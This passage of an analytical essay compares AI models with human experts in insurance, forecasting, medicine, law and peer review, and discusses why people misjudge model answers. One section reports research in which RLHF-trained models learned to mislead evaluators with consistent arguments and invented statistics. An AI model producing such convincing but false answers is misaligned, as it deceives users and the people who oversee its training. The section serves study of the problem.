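Insurers don't ask a new claims handler to process 300,000 cases without an error. People approve fraudulent claims, misread policies and get tired, so a firm that demands near-perfection from a model but not from people may keep a worse system. People also failed many of METR's tasks. Reading from METR's graph, Ord puts their success rate at about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and a little above 20% on tasks of 12 hours.

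Those people were skilled professionals, but they did each task as outsiders. METR says its human times are probably too long for experts who know the project, so a model's two-hour horizon may correspond to less than two hours of an employee's work. But METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

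For a fair comparison, the insurer should count every attempt, including abandoned ones, and count the $5 million errors separately from the cheap ones. It should also give the model and the human handlers the same safeguards. If a supervisor approves every large payment a handler makes, the insurer should test the model with that supervisor too.

Even then, comparing rates of rare errors requires a very large sample. If handlers make a serious error in 0.1% of claims and the model in 0.2%, the insurer would need about 23,500 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Old claims could supply the handlers' sample if the insurer has audited them. If it hasn't, it doesn't know how often its handlers make these errors, so it can't say they are safer than the model. It could still give luggage claims to the model and keep factory claims with people.

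## How models do in forecasting, medicine, law and the assessment of research

Forecasting, medicine, law and the assessment of research differ in how well anyone can find out the right answer. People can check a forecast against what happens, but they often never learn whether a conference was right to reject a research paper.

### Forecasting against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which they could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

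The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

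By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the institute could no longer distinguish several systems' accuracy from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them.

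Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, where looking up past values gives a model a big advantage. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions, and was the first named system to do so.

The institute says that the results suggest parity more than a win for AI, and the only evidence for parity is the lack of a significant difference. The human data are also limited. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reports that they come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and none of the AI systems answered the same questions.

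ForecastBench avoids this problem by comparing each forecaster with the market. On the superforecasters' 57 questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions. Its lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in Cassi's margin over the market, whose 95% interval runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403.

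Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. The objection is fair, because the superforecasters lost the benefit of arguing with each other, but it is a little overstated, because ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel out. *Not So Fast* also notes that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which should at least replace the two-year-old baseline.

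### How much comes from the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can usually see a recent market price for each market question, so a system could do quite well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus worked out what copying alone would score on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
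| --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which had no search tools, did hardly better than chance without the market price. With the price, they did worse by adjusting it than they would have done by repeating it. Clinicians who overruled a formula also did worse than if they had followed it.

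Most of the elaborate systems also failed to improve on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. This standard is slightly harsh, because the price in the prompt was ten days older. But about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying even that older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to a convincing win over the market, so Cassi's system probably does more than copy the price.

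Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, while superforecasters beat the market. This is some evidence that AI systems rely on the market where good human forecasters don't, but the test covered only one kind of question, and Good Judgment's business depends on the human forecasters.

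### Forecasting against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99.

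On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 70% and the bots 67%, the bots lose 4.4 points. These are the bots' average scores, with the summer result from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
| --- | --- |
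| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then nearly caught up. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that its Pros led "by a large margin", but neither 2026 tournament supports that any longer.

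The spring result also allows a non-inferiority test. Its 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots pass if the tester accepts a shortfall of 5 points but fail if the tester accepts only 3. A 5-point shortfall is about the difference between forecasting 70% and forecasting 66.6%. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won.

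Individual people still had an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. A single bot can therefore be expected to do worse than the team results suggest. The best one scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring. Adding more bots doesn't solve this either, since Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

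On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. The human entrants are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The comparison with Pro forecasters is better evidence, and in it the bots are very slightly behind.

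Betting profits are another measure of forecasting skill, and a model can't earn them by copying the market. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how a typical AI forecaster would do. FutureSearch's gain is more relevant, but a few months is too short to rule out luck.

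### When to use an AI forecaster

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If a wrong decision costs $1 million, saving $10,000 per forecast makes up for one extra wrong decision in 100, a trade-off many organisations should accept on present evidence. If a wrong decision costs $100 million, the saving makes up for only one extra in 10,000, a difference too small for a tournament of 99 questions to detect.

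The good results also come from questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has had competent AI forecasters for long enough to test them on questions that take years. Conditional questions ask how likely something is if something else happens first, such as whether crime will rise if a city cuts its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that models had done significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought that AI had improved since but was still behind top superforecasters.

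Unfortunately, the foundation officer's question about the vaccine project is both conditional and long-term, and there is no market price to start from.

Telling the Future concludes from the bots' success that judgement matters less in forecasting than its author used to believe. He still thinks that AI has worse judgement than people, because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But people often rely on that sense because a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do the analysis. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This explanation of how the bots caught up is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the others.

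### Medicine

Medical studies have an answer to score against, but until recently most of them were small and used models that are now old. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies of diagnosis published up to June 2024. The models were right 52.1% of the time on average. Only 17 of the studies also tested physicians, and these are the differences:

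| Compared with | Physicians' lead in accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-expert physicians | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Expert physicians | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The interval in the middle row is so wide that the models could have been about 15 points worse or 15 points better than ordinary doctors, so the row doesn't prove that they were equally good. The expert physicians' lead is clearer, but most of the results come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a hospital can't learn much from it about a current model.

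Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the sets of cases were small or the model might have seen them in training. A few used only six or seven cases. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies didn't report their prompts in a standard way, so the pooled figure may mix results from good and careless prompts.

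A team led by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a better comparison in 2026. It used OpenAI's o1 series, early models that reason at length before they answer. In one experiment, the model and two experienced physicians diagnosed 76 real emergency patients from their records. Other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, when the records held the least information, the model's diagnosis was exact or very close for about 67% of patients, against 50% to 55% for the two physicians. The gap was smaller by the time the patients were admitted.

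Real records are a much better test than textbook cases, though with 76 patients each percentage could be off by about 11 points either way. Like the model, the physicians had to work from text alone, without seeing or questioning the patient. Emergency doctors at triage also have to decide who can't wait, which is often more important than naming the eventual diagnosis.

In all of these tests, someone else had already collected the facts. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when patients have to supply them. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly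 to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, even though a model would have scored 95% in a test on complete written cases. Users left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they often failed to include it in their final answer.

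Newer models might do better by asking more questions. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* mentions another trial, in which AMIE, a conversational system Google built to take patients' histories, did better than 20 primary care physicians in simulated text consultations. The patients were actors who had learned their cases. Neither trial shows how well a frightened person with real symptoms would do with a 2026 model.

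Models can also help when a professional supplies the facts. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits. During each visit in which clinicians had the tool, a model checked their notes and flagged likely mistakes. In a sample of records that physicians later reviewed, clinicians with the tool had made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study is one of the few large ones in ordinary care.

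In the Nairobi clinics, the model checked the clinicians' work and the clinicians still made the decisions, so the study can't show what would happen if a clinic handed diagnosis over to the model. It does suggest that the Oxford volunteers did so badly because they lacked the clinicians' ability to choose which symptoms to write down and to tell whether a warning made sense. In the cost rule, e must therefore be the error rate of the model working together with the person who describes the case to it and acts on its answer.

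### Law

In many legal cases, people can't agree on what counts as a mistake. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, faced this problem when they compared models with American federal judges in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a fictional war-crimes appeal that 31 judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts are supposed to follow.

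GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided more like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a case with a clearer legal answer. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 judges in the original experiment followed the law 52% of the time.

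If a judge's task is to apply the law as written, GPT-5 was much better at it than the judges. But many lawyers think that part of a judge's task is to notice when a rule would produce an injustice and look for a lawful way around it. On that view, some of the departures counted in the 48% were good judgement. We can't tell from the experiment how many, because judges also depart from a rule when they misread it, are in a hurry or like one side better. Meehl's broken-leg problem is harder in law, because no later event shows which departures were justified.

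Agreement with experts would be a poor standard here, as it was for Wittman's scale. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always follows the law would agree with a randomly chosen judge from the second experiment only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

A perfect score is also limited evidence of how well a model would judge real cases. In these experiments the facts were fixed and the file was short, while trial judges spend much of their time deciding which witness to believe. The judges knew their answers would not affect a real case and may have put in less effort than they would in court. The earlier experiments had been published, so a model could have learned about them in training. Consistency also does harm if every copy of a model applies a badly written rule in the same way.

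The American Arbitration Association, which provides private judges for commercial disputes, uses a model in real cases. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The developers used more than 1,500 past construction awards to build it. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, and then drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs the award.

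The association has chosen the part of the law where a model is most likely to do well. There are no witnesses to assess, many of the disputes resemble earlier ones, and both sides have consented. Letting the parties check the summary is also sensible, since they know the facts best and have a strong reason to correct errors. But they can't check the reasoning neutrally, so the arbitrator has to do that.

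An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may catch fewer mistakes than one who starts from the file. The association could measure this by having other arbitrators decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the draft. It could then count how often their decisions differ from the signed awards, though it would still have to decide which was better in each case.

### The assessment of research

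Reviewers of research disagree so much that it is hard to say what a good AI reviewer would have to match. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

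Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would therefore have agreed with either committee about 75% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa between the committees is only about 0.33.

Conferences have so far used models to help reviewers but not to make decisions. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial in 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. A model suggested improvements to some reviewers' drafts, for instance where a criticism was too vague. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% changed their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

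For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to the human reviews of nearly 23,000 papers. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. That is a surprisingly good result for the model, but it doesn't show that the AI reviews would lead to better decisions, because a reviewer can be right about many small flaws and still miss that the paper's main claim is worthless.

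Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do open-ended AI research. They didn't trust conference reviews as a test, because a company can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that gets in. Instead, they persuaded the researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to share their research questions and then grade the agents' papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resembles its training data.

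An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question, plus separate credit for experiments. The human authors rated one of the two resulting papers 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The agents did all the engineering without help, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments, and the human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

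The agents then abandoned those ideas too soon. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found they didn't work, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal existed. Both relied mostly on small, hand-picked or artificial data. David Africa, one of the human authors, saw the hypotheses become "narrower and less interesting" as each attempt failed.

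The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism at any time. One reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults that the human authors later found, such as the hand-picked data, but it mixed them with many minor complaints, and the agents gave serious and trivial complaints similar weight. They added caveats when they should have started again, though both agents had used less than half of their budget for running the model.

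Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that models can already judge research, even if they can't yet do it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a weak reject where the human reviewers gave a reject or a strong reject. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers. A proper test of AI reviewers would mix the agents' papers with good ones and check whether the reviewers could tell them apart.

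Kirgis and colleagues list the study's obvious limits as a test of agents. It covers two papers. The graders had their own answers to the same questions, and they knew that a machine had written the papers. Several of the organisers were publicly sceptical that AI would soon take over AI research. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. That agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, but it found realistic data, which the first agent had mostly not used.

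The study also has no human baseline for the same conditions, so it doesn't show that the agents did worse than a person would have in the same time. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a paper that a good researcher wrote in six days might have been rejected too. But the authors' main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning, and more time would probably not have fixed those, since the agents left so much of their budget unused.

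### Whether models do better where answers are easier to check

Results are very strong in forecasting, which has the clearest answers, and weak in the assessment of research, which has the least clear. But these studies can't establish that models do better where answers are clearer, because they tested models of different ages. The forecasting results come from 2026 systems, while the Oxford trial and most of the pooled medical studies used models from 2024 or earlier. The best score in any of the four fields is GPT-5's in the car-accident case. Law is one of the fields where people agree least on what a good decision is, but that experiment tested a part of the law with a definite answer.

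There is still good reason to expect faster progress where answers are easy to check, because developers can test and adjust their systems repeatedly. A forecasting start-up can give its system only the information available on some past date, see how well it predicts what came next, change the instructions and try again. Nobody can do this for the persona paper, because there is no score to improve until an expert has spent days reading. Kirgis and colleagues note that an AI reviewer that could reliably judge research would change this, since developers could use its verdicts to train models.

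Their own experiment is the most direct evidence, because it compares parts of one job done by the same agent. The agents succeeded at the engineering, where a program either runs or doesn't, and failed at deciding what the results meant. But both papers also ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which is very easy to check and would have been enough to get them rejected without a review. The Oxford trial also shows that checkable answers don't guarantee good results. The scenarios and correct answers were the same whether the model worked alone or with a user, but the success rate fell from about 95% alone to less than 35% with a user.

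It is easier to be sure how well models do in some fields than in others. After 99 questions, Metaculus could say with reasonable confidence that its bots were less than 5 points behind the Pros. If a conference replaced its reviewers with a model, a quarter of its decisions might change, but it could expect the same if it replaced them with other people, so the changes alone would not show that the model was a worse reviewer.

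## Why non-experts misjudge what a model can do

Hardly anyone tests a model on hundreds of cases before using it. People ask a question, read the answer and decide whether it seems right. But someone who can't do a task often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. For example, a family deciding whether to accept an insurer's offer after a fire can ask a model what their policy covers, but if they need to ask, they probably can't tell whether it interpreted the exclusions correctly.

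### Text that always sounds sure

People who are guessing usually hesitate or admit it, but models tend to explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers lose a sign they normally rely on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people judge answers without that sign. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions came from academic and professional subjects that most participants knew little about, and the rest were trivia.

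For random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one 59% to 60% of the time with each of the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Guessing would give 50%. A model also computes a probability for each answer, which users normally don't see, and this was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were doubtful, but readers couldn't get that information from the explanations.

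In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Readers had less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure", so people do notice doubt when an answer includes it. They also had more confidence in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and still more in answers with long explanations. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation was typically 115 words and a short one 34. The extra length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which they did 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

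On the academic questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. Like Meehl's clinicians, they would have been right more often if they had never overruled the machine.

Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may account for some of this. Steyvers and colleagues used a higher proportion of questions on which the models were unsure than the original benchmark does, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of them right. A participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated how well they did here. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong. Current models get far more of these questions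 right, so their readers see fewer wrong answers, but a reader who lacks the knowledge still has to judge each answer from its text alone.

### Expecting a model's abilities to hang together like a person's

People usually assume that a colleague who can do calculus can also add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about models. They asked people online to estimate how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

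People tended to reason about the model as they would about a person. If it got an easy question wrong, they expected it to fail on a harder one, while a right answer changed their expectations little. But a model can fail an easy question and still answer a harder one. The largest version of Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also identified Hume's view of morality but couldn't say which of two described actions was clearly wrong.

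A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. She sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. She sees the second solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions, so it gets the 100 single-variable ones wrong.

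To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict what people would believe, then compared the predictions with how eight models actually performed. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match:

| | User relies on the model if it is at least 50% likely to be right | User requires 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (7B), one of the smallest | 0.466 | 0.392 |
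| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4, the most capable | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 did best of the models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. The gap in the second case is tiny and comes from predicted beliefs and a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that stronger models are riskier. It is more worrying that all the scores in the last column are low. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have given those wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right.

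When Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate for one question after seeing the answer to the other. For instance, they wouldn't use a correct answer about a television sitcom to predict performance in arithmetic. The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar habit among newspaper readers and named it the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Readers find an article about their own field full of mistakes, then believe the next article, about a country they have never visited.

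An accountant may catch a model misstating a tax rule, then accept what it tells her about her back pain. She has some reason to treat the two separately, because a model can be much better at one subject than another, and she probably asked a harder question about tax than about her back. But both answers may have the same fault, such as filling gaps with invented details, and she would notice it only in her own field. The tax mistake should therefore lower her trust in the medical answer at least somewhat.

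### What misplaced trust cost a group of consultants

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The figures here come from Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

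In one part of the trial, consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, all steps in developing a new product and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. The other part used a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, in which consultants had to compare a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

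These people weren't novices, and most of them could evidently solve the case themselves. Most likely, some accepted a plausible recommendation from the model instead of doing their own analysis. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of the model's abilities a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

The study appeared in Organization Science in March 2026, according to Harvard's D3 (2026), but it tested a model from 2023, and a current model might well solve the same case. The researchers also chose this case to make GPT-4 fail, so it isn't clear how often consultants meet such cases at work. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate a net effect from the 19-point loss and the gains.

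### Training a model on people's approval

Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this training may reward answers for being convincing rather than correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

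The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write their own tests and run the code. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table covers cases where both versions were wrong:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
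| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the models were right. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that it was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The programs written by the trained model were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

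*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later undermined part of this result. It found that the original experiment's code had cut the stories off early. In about 86% to 88% of the examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The system that rewarded the model never received the story at all. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

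Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the two story settings, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

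That seems right, but flaws in how the model learned to be convincing don't change how people responded to its answers. The evaluators had the whole story and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Three minutes is very little for a story of several thousand words, so a reader with several hours would probably do better. But people who ask a model about a long document usually want to avoid spending that much time on it.

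### When experts are wrong about their own work

Expertise makes it easier to judge an answer, but it doesn't necessarily help people judge how useful a model is to them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

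In a 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists expected a reduction of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers could recognize good code, but they misjudged how AI affected the time their work took. That is harder to judge because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Someone who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI can't tell that it would have taken 60 without it. Managers who ask their staff whether a model saves time have the same problem.

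The result soon became dated. In February 2026 METR published a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. The trial was therefore missing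 many of the tasks and people that AI helped most, and METR called its data "very weak evidence" of how much the saving had grown.

By then, programmers who felt that AI made them faster may well have been right, though how much faster is still uncertain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

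A programmer who correctly judges that AI has sped up her own work can also misjudge its effect on her team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. In May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The person who writes the code sees the gain, but much of the extra work goes to whoever reviews the code or fixes it later.

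### Judging a model by an old one

Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools is making the opposite mistake and underrating them. Someone who tries a model once on a question from work and gets nonsense may also underrate it. Vafa and colleagues predicted that people would change their estimate of a model after 46% of its wrong answers but only 32% of its right ones.

Underestimating a model is also harder to correct than trusting it too much. People who trust a model too much keep using it, so they may eventually run into an error they recognise, but people who gave up on it in 2024 don't see what later models can do. An impression of a human colleague might stay accurate for years, whereas Metaculus's bots went from far behind the professional forecasters to almost level with them in about a year. An opinion of what models can do can therefore go out of date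 quickly, though the Metaculus results don't measure how many people hold an outdated one.

People who use only free versions may get a misleading impression of AI even if their experience is recent, because companies usually keep their strongest models, or the settings that let a model work longest on a problem, for paying customers. One lawyer may report that AI is useless for contracts and another that it does them well, and both reports may be accurate because the lawyers used different systems with the same brand name.

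METR's follow-up shows that research can also underrate models. The programmers who relied on AI most were the least willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. A study of the remaining programmers will tend to find smaller benefits than the heaviest users get, and this gap may widen as more people refuse to work without AI.

Trying the newest model only helps people who can judge its answers. A patient who distrusted a model's diagnosis in 2024 may find a 2026 model's diagnosis more convincing because it is more accurate, or only because it is better explained.

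### Whether people can hand over work they can't evaluate

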